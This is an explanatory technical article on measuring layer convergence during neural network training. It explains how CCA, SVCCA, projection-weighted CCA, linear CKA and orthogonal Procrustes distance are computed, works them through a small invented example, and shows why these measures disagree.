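# Measuring how neural network layers converge during training with CCA and CKA

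## Hidden representations, checkpoints and what it means for a layer to converge

A neural network is a stack of simple numerical functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and passes numbers to the second, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The numbers that determine what each layer computes are the network's weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs are good enough to use.

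Since 2017, researchers have studied how layers converge by saving copies of a network during training and scoring how closely each layer of each copy resembles the same layer of the finished network. The best-known finding is bottom-up convergence, in which layers near the input settle before layers near the output. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers in *SVCCA* (2017). It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the networks and how much from the method of measurement, partly because the answer depends on how convergence is defined.

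### A layer as a matrix

Each layer contains units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and usually puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. (ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the network processes four photographs. Writing down the activations gives a table like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

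| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This table is the layer's representation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a matrix $R$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrix contains the neurons' outputs for a chosen set of inputs, not the weights, so different photographs would give a different matrix. In practice, it has thousands of rows and hundreds or thousands of columns. In a language model, each row corresponds to a token (a word or piece of a word).

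A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so researchers must also decide how to treat those positions. Raghu and colleagues treated each position as an extra input when comparing a layer with itself at another point in training, which leaves one column per filter. When comparing different layers, they counted every position as a separate neuron.

Before comparing two matrices, researchers usually subtract each column's mean. In the table, this gives neuron 1 the values +2, +2, −2, −2 and neuron 2 the values +1, +1, −1, −1. The two neurons rise and fall together, so they vary along a single direction, made of two parts neuron 1 to one part neuron 2. That direction separates animals from vehicles and carries about 95 percent of the layer's total variance. Neuron 3 carries the other 5 percent. These directions, ranked by how much variance each carries,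 are the principal components of the representation. Similarity measures differ considerably in how much weight they give to large and small components.

### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. To follow a layer through training, a researcher loads each checkpoint, runs the same inputs through it and records the layer's activations as a matrix.

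Many of the language-model studies use Pythia, a family of open models released with their intermediate checkpoints. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one from before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The original suite has one run for each model size. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. A seed is the random number that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its training data, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a result depends on chance.

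The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes can be measured. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of early changes at the output end of language models, needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, which ruled out a number of public suites. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. If the layers of such a model converged in a definite order during the first 1,000 steps, its public checkpoints would not show that order.

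### Why neurons in two networks do not line up

The obvious way to compare two representations is to subtract one matrix from the other. For two separately trained networks this gives nonsense. Take the layer in the table and swap neurons 1 and 3, together with their incoming weights, then make the matching swap in the weights of the next layer. Two columns of the matrix have changed places, and the network's output is the same as before on every possible input. *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) puts this in one line:

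$$w_{\ell+1}\,\pi^{-1}\,\sigma(\pi\, w_\ell\, x) = w_{\ell+1}\,\sigma(w_\ell\, x)$$

Here $w_\ell$ and $w_{\ell+1}$ are the weights of two successive layers, $x$ is the input to the first, $\pi$ reorders the neurons and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The identity holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and in the same way.

Training does not favour any particular ordering of a layer's neurons. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that reordering a network's starting weights reorders its trained weights in the same way. If a layer's starting weights are all drawn independently from one distribution, every ordering of its neurons after training is equally likely. Neuron 17 in one run therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in another, so comparing individual neurons across seeds requires matching them first. *Latent States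 in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, pairs neurons by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights.

Unlike reordering, rotation mixes neurons together. If we rotate the first two axes of the example so that the first one points along the main principal component, neuron 1 has the value 4.92 for both animals and 0.45 for both vehicles, while neuron 2 has the value 0.89 for every input. The columns look quite different, but the distance between each pair of inputs is unchanged. For example, the cat's row and the truck's row are 4.47 apart both before and after the rotation.

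Whether a network can absorb a rotation without any change in its output depends on where in the network it happens. In an ordinary hidden layer it generally cannot, since applying ReLU and then rotating gives a different answer from rotating and then applying ReLU. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have a place where it can. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation of this stream leaves the output unchanged, provided that the weights writing to the stream apply the rotation and the weights reading from it undo the rotation. The only nonlinear operation on the stream itself is a normalisation that divides each row by its length, and rotation does not alter lengths. (The proof covers one kind of normalisation, RMSNorm. Models with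 the other common kind, LayerNorm, need a conversion first, which also leaves the output alone.)

A similarity score can also ignore every invertible linear change to a layer's activations. If the activations $X$ became $XA$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the next layer could compensate exactly by changing its weights from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$. Raghu and colleagues took this as a reason to ignore all such changes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) objected that training is sensitive to the relative scale of directions, and that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. A score that ignores relative scale discards this similarity. They argued that a score should ignore only rotations and overall size. This disagreement is the main reason more than one measure is in use.

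Treating rotated representations as equivalent is only an approximation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one language model to its best-correlated unit in another, then rotated one model's axes at random and matched again. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation on new sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, but still fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find. So although the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, the axes are not entirely arbitrary, and a measure that ignores rotation cannot detect this small agreement between models.

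### Within a single run

These obstacles are weaker for checkpoints from one training run. A training step changes the weights slightly but doesn't reorder the neurons, so column 17 describes the same unit at step 10,000 and step 143,000. We can therefore also use simple measures, such as the Euclidean distance between two matrices or the cosine of the angle between them.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested a CCA-based measure against cosine and Euclidean distance, both within a single network during training and between separately trained networks. In recurrent language models, which process text one word at a time, they compared each layer throughout training with its own final state. All three measures showed the lower layers settling first, but cosine and Euclidean distance were much noisier.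 Between separately trained image classifiers, only the CCA-based measure detected a difference between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled ones, and it found that difference in the later layers.

Ignoring rotations within a run is a choice about what counts as change. If a layer's representation slowly rotates while the layers above adjust to it, Euclidean distance counts the rotation as change, but a rotation-invariant score does not. Euclidean distance is therefore more useful for someone who wants to know whether the weights have stopped moving, while a rotation-invariant score suits a researcher who cares only about how the layer arranges its inputs relative to one another.

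### Three ways to compare checkpoints

Most studies compare each checkpoint with the last one to measure how far a layer still has to go. Nearly every claim about bottom-up convergence rests on this design. Raghu and colleagues scored every layer at every saved step against every layer of the finished network, which can also reveal a layer that resembles some other layer's final state. The weakness of the design is that the scores depend on when training stops. The last checkpoint matches itself perfectly, so every layer ends with a score of 1, even if it was still changing quickly when training stopped. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) scored Pythia checkpoints with a different kind of measure and found that only the first two layers levelled off before the end of training. The other layers reached 1 only because the last checkpoint was compared with itself.

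Comparing each checkpoint with the next measures how fast a layer is changing, regardless of where it ends up. A layer that drifts steadily can score close to 1 on every comparison and still change a lot in total. The score also depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are one step apart at the start of training and 1,000 steps apart later, so a dip in the score may only reflect a longer gap.

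The third design compares every pair of checkpoints. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and drew a heat map for each layer, with training time along both axes. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each checkpoint with itself, and the cells beside it compare neighbouring times. Each row compares one epoch with the whole run. The bottom row shows how similar the layer remains to its random starting state, and the top row gives the usual comparison with the final state. Bright square blocks along the diagonal mark periods when the layer changed little, separated by faster change. A single curve of similarity to the last checkpoint would show all of this as one rise. In some layers, though not all, the blocks coincided with the stages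 of fitting, in which the network first learned general patterns, then memorised odd or mislabelled examples, then continued training after it already fit everything.

All three designs reduce a comparison to one number, which loses some detail. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) took one layer after one epoch as a reference and used CKA to compare it with all 12 layers over 120 epochs. The scores followed the general trend but did not show which features had appeared or vanished. Two layers can also have a high CKA score while encoding different features.

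Another way to check a layer is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tests what information the layer's activations carry, such as a photograph's class. Probes require labels and test only for the information those labels describe. Similarity scores can be computed without labels, but they don't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Sharon and Dar used both methods, training linear probes at different epochs and comparing how they divided the input space. Researchers can also compare outputs alone, but stable outputs do not imply stable layers because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ.

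### What "converges first" can mean

Plotting a layer's similarity to its own final representation over training gives its convergence curve. In symbols, $c_\ell(t) = s(R_\ell(t), R_\ell(T))$, where $R_\ell(t)$ is the representation of layer $\ell$ at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $s$ is whatever measure the researcher has chosen. Two such curves might look like this (again with invented numbers):

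| Share of training completed | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Which layer converges first? At the 20 percent mark the lower layer has the higher score, so by that reading it is ahead. A second reading goes by which layer crosses some threshold earlier. With the threshold at 0.90 the upper layer wins, since it has crossed by the halfway point and the lower layer has not. With the threshold at 0.45 the lower layer wins without any training at all. The third reading asks how much of its initial gap each layer has closed:

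$$g_\ell(t) = \frac{c_\ell(t) - c_\ell(0)}{1 - c_\ell(0)}$$

At 20 percent of training, the lower layer has closed half of its gap and the upper layer has closed two thirds of its own. Measured this way, the upper layer is ahead throughout training.

Published work tends to use the first two readings. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compares Pythia models of different sizes by their average CKA score at a fixed time. After 20 percent of training, the score for one type of layer component was 0.8 in the largest model tested and around 0.5 in the two smallest. The paper also counts a layer as converging early if its score reaches 0.45 within the first 10 percent of training. Neither reading accounts for a layer's starting score.

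A layer can be close to its final state because it learned quickly or because it barely learned at all, and both cases can produce much the same curve. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several things researchers have meant by calling training bottom-up. One is that deeper layers move further from their starting weights while shallow ones stay close. Others are that the loss, the error that training minimizes, is smoother with respect to the shallow layers, which lets them learn faster, and that the updates reaching those layers fade as the loss falls.

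### Why the order of learning matters

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that explaining its behaviour means explaining how that behaviour developed. They add that a developer who can tell where a run is heading can intervene before an unwanted behaviour becomes fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, a research programme that applies the same idea to a network's internal mechanisms and looks for the stages that come before each one forms. If layers converge in a fixed order, any such account has to fit that order, since later structures would have to build on earlier ones that had already stopped changing. Training could also use less computation, because layers that have converged don't need further updates.

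Convergence curves can support these uses only if they reflect real properties of the layers, which researchers can test in several ways. If the lower layers have converged early, freezing their weights at that point should do little harm to the final network. A trustworthy similarity score should fall when a change damages the network and stay steady when the change is harmless. If the order in which layers converge is a property of the networks rather than of the measure, it should stay the same under another measure and after correcting for each layer's initial score.

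## How CCA, SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and CKA are computed

Most convergence studies use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), singular vector CCA (SVCCA), projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). A fifth measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, is older than most of these but entered this literature later. Each measure compares two representations of the same inputs and returns a single number. They differ mainly in how heavily they weight each direction by its variance.

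In the formulas, $X$ and $Y$ are the two representations. Each has $n$ rows, one per input. $X$ has $p_1$ columns and $Y$ has $p_2$, with $p_1 \le p_2$. Every column has a mean of zero.

A small invented example is enough to make the measures disagree. Take four inputs (the cat, dog, truck and ship again) and three patterns of activation across them:

$$u_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \qquad u_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

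The pattern $u_1$ separates animals from vehicles, $u_2$ groups the cat with the truck, and $u_3$ groups the cat with the ship. Each has length 1, and no two of them correlate. Now suppose a layer has two neurons, and that training could take it from the early checkpoint to either of two late ones:

| Checkpoint | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $3u_1$ | $u_2$ |
| Late A | $3u_1$ | $u_3$ |
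| Late B | $3u_3$ | $u_2$ |

In all three, neuron 1 carries 90 percent of the variance, because $3^2/(3^2 + 1^2) = 0.9$. The layer keeps its strong pattern and replaces its weak one on the way to late A, and does the reverse on the way to late B.

### CCA

CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, with the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left:

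$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\, w_Y^i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_X^i,\, Yw_Y^i) \quad \text{subject to } Xw_X^i \perp Xw_X^j,\;\; Yw_Y^i \perp Yw_Y^j \;\text{ for all } j<i$$

The weighted sums $Xw_X^i$ and $Yw_Y^i$ are the canonical variables.

In practice there is no need to search for the pairs one at a time. Morcos and colleagues set out the usual shortcut, which starts by whitening each representation, that is, rescaling its principal components so that they all have the same variance. Let $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ be the whitened matrices, with columns of length 1. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. (A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its main perpendicular axes.) The usual summary is their mean:

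$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

Whitening turns the early checkpoint into $u_1$ and $u_2$, and late A into $u_1$ and $u_3$. The two share only $u_1$, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and the mean is 0.5. Late B becomes $u_3$ and $u_2$ and shares only $u_2$ with the early checkpoint, so the mean is again 0.5. Whitening removed the factor of 3, which was all that distinguished the strong pattern from the weak one.

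Some papers average the squared correlations instead, which generally gives a lower score. In the example, both averages are the same because every correlation is 0 or 1.

### SVCCA

A real layer has hundreds of directions, and many of them carry almost no variance. Whitening scales these up to the same variance as the rest. Raghu and colleagues considered most of them noise and had some evidence that a network can do without them. In 2017 they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that aligned best between two networks trained from different random seeds. The restricted network classified images almost as accurately as before, without retraining.

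SVCCA therefore removes the small directions before running CCA:

1. Find the principal components of $X$ and keep the fewest top ones that together explain 99 percent of its variance. Do the same for $Y$.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced representations.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

If $k_X$ and $k_Y$ are the numbers of components kept, the score is

$$\bar\rho_{\text{SVCCA}} = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

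Raghu and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary layer of 50 directions and two wider layers of 200, both of which contain the original 50. The other 150 directions are noise in one wide layer and useful in the other. Plain CCA returns the same correlations when the original layer is compared with either wide layer. Removing the noise first reduces the noisy layer to 50 directions. The averaged score is still 1 in both cases because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, so only the number of directions kept distinguishes them.

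In the four-input example, the weaker neuron carries 10 percent of the variance, so a 99 percent threshold keeps it and SVCCA gives the same 0.5 as CCA for both late checkpoints. An 85 percent threshold keeps only the stronger neuron, and the score becomes 1 for late A and 0 for late B. SVCCA counts each direction fully or not at all, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove one.

Two SVCCA implementations with the same nominal threshold can give different scores on the same data, because the SVCCA paper is ambiguous about what "99 percent" refers to. Its main text describes a share of variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values themselves, and variance is proportional to their squares. The early checkpoint's singular values are 3 and 1, so the strong direction accounts for 90 percent of the total by variance but 75 percent by the appendix's formula.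 Under that formula, an 85 percent threshold would keep both neurons, and late A would score 0.5 instead of 1.

### Projection-weighted CCA

SVCCA still gives equal weight to every direction it keeps. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared layers of image classifiers and language models with their own final states, at a point in training when performance had already levelled off. Many of the canonical correlations were still well below 1. Directions that had stabilised early stayed stable, while the others kept changing. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were mostly noise, and that a plain mean of the correlations underestimates the similarity of two representations because it gives this noise full weight.

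PWCCA replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. The weight of each canonical variable depends on how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$th canonical variable of $X$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the column of activations for neuron $j$. For the early checkpoint, $u_1$ has a dot product of 3 with the first neuron and 0 with the second, so its weight is 3. The weight of $u_2$ is 1. Late A retains $u_1$ and scores $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, while late B retains $u_2$ and scores $1/(3+1) = 0.25$. This is the first measure to rank late A as closer.

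Morcos and colleagues also tested the weighting on synthetic data, in which two representations shared some directions and the rest were noise. As the share of noise directions grew, the plain mean fell sharply, the weighted mean hardly changed, and SVCCA was in between.

PWCCA takes its weights only from $X$, so exchanging $X$ and $Y$ can change the score. For example, if another late checkpoint has features $u_1$ and $3u_3$, it still has the animal pattern, but only faintly. Its PWCCA score is 0.75 with weights from the early checkpoint and 0.25 with weights from the late one. A convergence curve therefore depends on whether the weights come from each checkpoint in turn or from the finished network. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this in their comparisons by adding the scores from the two directions.

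The weights also depend on how the neurons' axes are oriented, because $\alpha_i$ adds up absolute values. Suppose the only pattern the two checkpoints share lies 30 degrees from $u_1$, toward $u_2$. PWCCA is then 0.57. Rotating the early checkpoint's two neurons by 45 degrees raises it to 0.63, even though the rotation leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence. The result is the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts $X$ from $Y$, which equals 0.9 for late A and 0.1 for late B.

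Papers also differ on what the weights are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines $\alpha_i$ as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical variable itself across the inputs. If the canonical variables all have length 1, this version gives $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal weight in the example, so PWCCA falls back to 0.5 for both late checkpoints. PWCCA values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

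### Linear CKA

CKA, introduced by Kornblith and colleagues, omits the whitening. It computes how similar the inputs are to one another within each layer, then compares those similarities between layers instead of finding matching directions.

For each pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two rows in $X$. This gives an $n \times n$ table, $XX^\top$, in which a large positive number means that the layer responds to the two inputs in a similar way. Make the same table for $Y$. Then treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cat's row of the table looks like this at each checkpoint:

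| Checkpoint | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.5 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Late A | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Late B | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2 | 2 |

At the early checkpoint and at late A, the cat resembles the dog and differs from both vehicles. At late B, it resembles the ship. Multiplying the cat's early row by its late A row, entry by entry, and summing the products gives 20.25. The same calculation with its late B row gives 0.25, and multiplying any of the three rows by itself gives 20.5. The other three inputs have the same totals, so CKA is $20.25/20.5 \approx 0.99$ for late A and $0.25/20.5 \approx 0.01$ for late B.

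The formula doesn't require the $n \times n$ tables, which would be very large for thousands of inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The squared norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the products gives the same number as taking the dot product of every neuron in $X$ with every neuron in $Y$ and summing the squares of those dot products. The numerator uses the second calculation.

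The "kernel" in the name is the function that scores each pair of inputs. Linear CKA uses a plain dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that gives more weight to inputs that are close together, found similar results in most experiments, and used the linear version by default. Gröger and colleagues note that on centred data, linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976.

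Unlike PWCCA, CKA weights directions by their variance in both representations, so the order of the two doesn't affect the result. It also needs no matrix decomposition. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, CKA was much better than the CCA measures at matching corresponding layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds. Its values are too high when there are few inputs relative to the layer's width, and a version called debiased CKA corrects for this.

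### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* for returning to a classical measure that researchers comparing networks had mostly overlooked. They criticized CKA because it barely changed when they deleted all but a representation's largest principal components.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains between two representations after rotating (and if necessary reflecting) one of them to fit the other as closely as possible:

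$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The last term, $\|X^\top Y\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of those singular values, so CKA gives more weight to the largest ones.

The raw distance grows with the size of the activations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports raw distances from 632 to 1471 and notes that 632 is neither large nor small without a scale. For one architecture, a distance of 776.6 was only 0.30 of the maximum possible. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each representation by its Frobenius norm, $\|X\|_F$, before comparing them. They then report the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2. In the example, it is 0.2 for late A and 1.8 for late B.

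Mean CCA is the same calculation as the Procrustes distance, except that it whitens both representations first. Without whitening, each representation is scaled to unit size and rotated to best match the other, and the cosine similarity between them is then 0.9 for late A and 0.1 for late B. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that whitening both representations before the rotation turns this cosine into the mean canonical correlation, which is 0.5 for both late A and late B. The paper also defines a family of measures between these two, which whiten only partly.

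They also point out that the Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from one representation to another is never more than the total distance of a route through a third. For checkpoints, this means that a layer's distance from its final state cannot exceed the sum of the steps it takes to get there. CKA and mean CCA scores carry no such guarantee, although taking the arccosine of mean CCA provides one. (The guarantee also fails for the *squared* Procrustes distance that Ding and colleagues report.)

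### Why the measures disagree

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CCA and CKA in a common form that makes the difference between them easy to see. Let $u_X^i$ be the pattern across inputs of the $i$th principal component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be its variance, up to a constant factor. Define $u_Y^j$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ in the same way for $Y$. The squared dot product $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$ is the overlap between two components. It equals 1 if their patterns are the same (or exact opposites) and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations is then

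$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$$

and linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between every component of one layer and every component of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components.

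In the example, each comparison has just one overlap that isn't zero. For late A it is the match on $u_1$, which has a variance of 9 in both checkpoints, so CKA weights it by $9 \times 9 = 81$. For late B it is the match on $u_2$, with a weight of $1 \times 1 = 1$. CCA gives each match a weight of 1. Putting the five measures together shows how steeply each one favours the strong pattern:

| Measure | Late A | Late B | Weight of strong pattern to weak pattern |
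|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 : 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 : 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 : 1 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (squared distance, unit size) | 0.20 | 1.80 | 9 : 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 | 81 : 1 |

The Procrustes row shows a distance, so a lower number means more similar. The strong pattern is three times as large as the weak one. PWCCA uses this ratio unchanged, the Procrustes distance effectively squares it, and CKA raises it to the fourth power.

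SVCCA also fits the common form, as a truncated sum. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses a variant that keeps exactly ten components of each representation. Its score is the sum of the 100 overlaps between the two sets of components, divided by ten. All other overlaps are left out.

Kornblith and colleagues also describe a regularised form of CCA that weights each component by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is an adjustable constant. When $\kappa$ is zero, every component has a weight of 1 and the result is CCA. As $\kappa$ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to variance and, with suitable normalisation, the result is CKA. They advise against using this form for exploratory work because the user would have to choose $\kappa$, which would make it less clear what "similar" means.

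The disagreement is over whether a direction with more variance should get more weight. Kornblith and colleagues think it should, partly because training is sensitive to scale. In a linear model, gradient descent (the standard training method) learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance. But a direction with little variance can still carry information that the next layer uses, since large weights in that layer can amplify it.

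The choice between CCA and CKA can greatly change a convergence curve. If a layer's few highest-variance directions settle early and its many low-variance ones settle late, its CKA curve will be close to 1 while its mean CCA curve is still rising. If two layers differ in how unevenly their variance is spread, CKA and CCA may also give different orders of convergence.

### What each measure ignores

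A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation never alters the score. Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues both tabulate these invariances, and for the five measures they come to this:

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Same score if $X$ and $Y$ change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
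| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Yes | Only after scaling to unit size | No | Yes |

Reordering the neurons only changes the order of the terms in the sum for $\alpha_i$, so it does not affect PWCCA, although Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order. PWCCA does depend on the axes of $X$, the representation that supplies the weights, but it is unaffected by any invertible linear change to $Y$.

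Rescaling the neurons of $X$ can change its PWCCA score with another representation, such as a later checkpoint, because it can change the weights. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* appears to contradict the table, because it describes PWCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map. It compares a layer with a copy in which each neuron's activations are multiplied by a different constant. CCA and PWCCA both give exactly 1, while SVCCA gives between 0.97 and 0.99 because the rescaling changes which directions survive its threshold. PWCCA gives 1 here whatever the weights are, because the canonical correlations between a layer and its rescaled copy all equal 1.

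Kornblith and colleagues point out that a similarity measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must be unaffected by every invertible linear map. This is because any such map is equivalent to a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation (allowing for reflections).

CCA can miss real structure because it ignores the scale of each neuron's activations. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared ten transformers trained to translate English into German. A step in each sublayer multiplies every neuron's activation by its own learned constant. After this step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers, and feed-forward sublayers resembled other feed-forward sublayers. The pattern was consistent across the ten networks. CCA scores were necessarily the same before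 and after the step, and they did not show the checkerboard.

### Layers with more neurons than inputs

Invariance to all invertible linear maps has a more serious cost when layers are wide. Kornblith and colleagues proved the following theorem. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, both of rank $n$ (the rank is the number of independent directions). Let $s$ be any similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then for every third representation $Z$,

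$$s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

A matrix with $n$ rows can have rank $n$ only if it has at least $n$ columns, so the theorem applies only to layers at least as wide as the number of inputs. It implies that such a measure gives all of these layers the same score, whether their activations come from a trained network, an untrained network or a random number generator.

The proof constructs an invertible linear map that turns $X$ into $Y$. Adding $p-n$ rows to the bottom of $X$, linearly independent of one another and perpendicular to the existing rows, gives an invertible square matrix $X'$. Extending $Y$ in the same way gives $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is also invertible, and since $X'A = Y'$, the top $n$ rows give $XA = Y$. The measure is invariant to invertible linear maps, so $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$.

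A wide enough layer can produce any pattern across the inputs as a weighted sum of its neurons. CCA compares the sets of patterns that two layers can produce, and when both layers are this wide, both sets contain every possible pattern.

Centring the columns removes one dimension, so the problem arises at $n-1$ neurons, or three neurons for four inputs. Suppose the early checkpoint has a third neuron with the faint activation $0.01u_3$, and late B has a third neuron with $0.01u_1$. The neurons in each layer now span $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, so all three canonical correlations equal 1. Mean CCA between the two checkpoints rises from 0.5 to 1. PWCCA is not invariant to linear maps, but it still rises from 0.25 to 1 because it is a weighted average of correlations that all equal 1. CKA stays at 0.01. SVCCA stays at 0.5 because it discards the faint neurons, but it does this only because they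 fall below its threshold.

This can easily happen with real networks. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has images, so a meaningful CCA score could require more images than the network was trained on. The score also starts to rise well before the limit. For two unrelated random layers, the average squared canonical correlation is about $p_2/(n-1)$, so two layers of 500 neurons would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs.

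### Convolutional layers

For convolutional layers, the shape of the matrix depends on how the researcher treats positions in the image. notebook.community's *002 CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a tutorial by the developers of SVCCA, runs 1,000 images through a layer with 64 filters and a 16 by 16 grid of positions. If each position counts as an extra input, the matrix has 256,000 rows and 64 columns. CCA works well on a matrix of this shape, and the tutorial reports that using only half the rows makes very little difference. If each position counts as a separate neuron, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. That is far beyond the limit set by the width theorem, so plain CCA would give a score of 1 for almost any pair of such layers.

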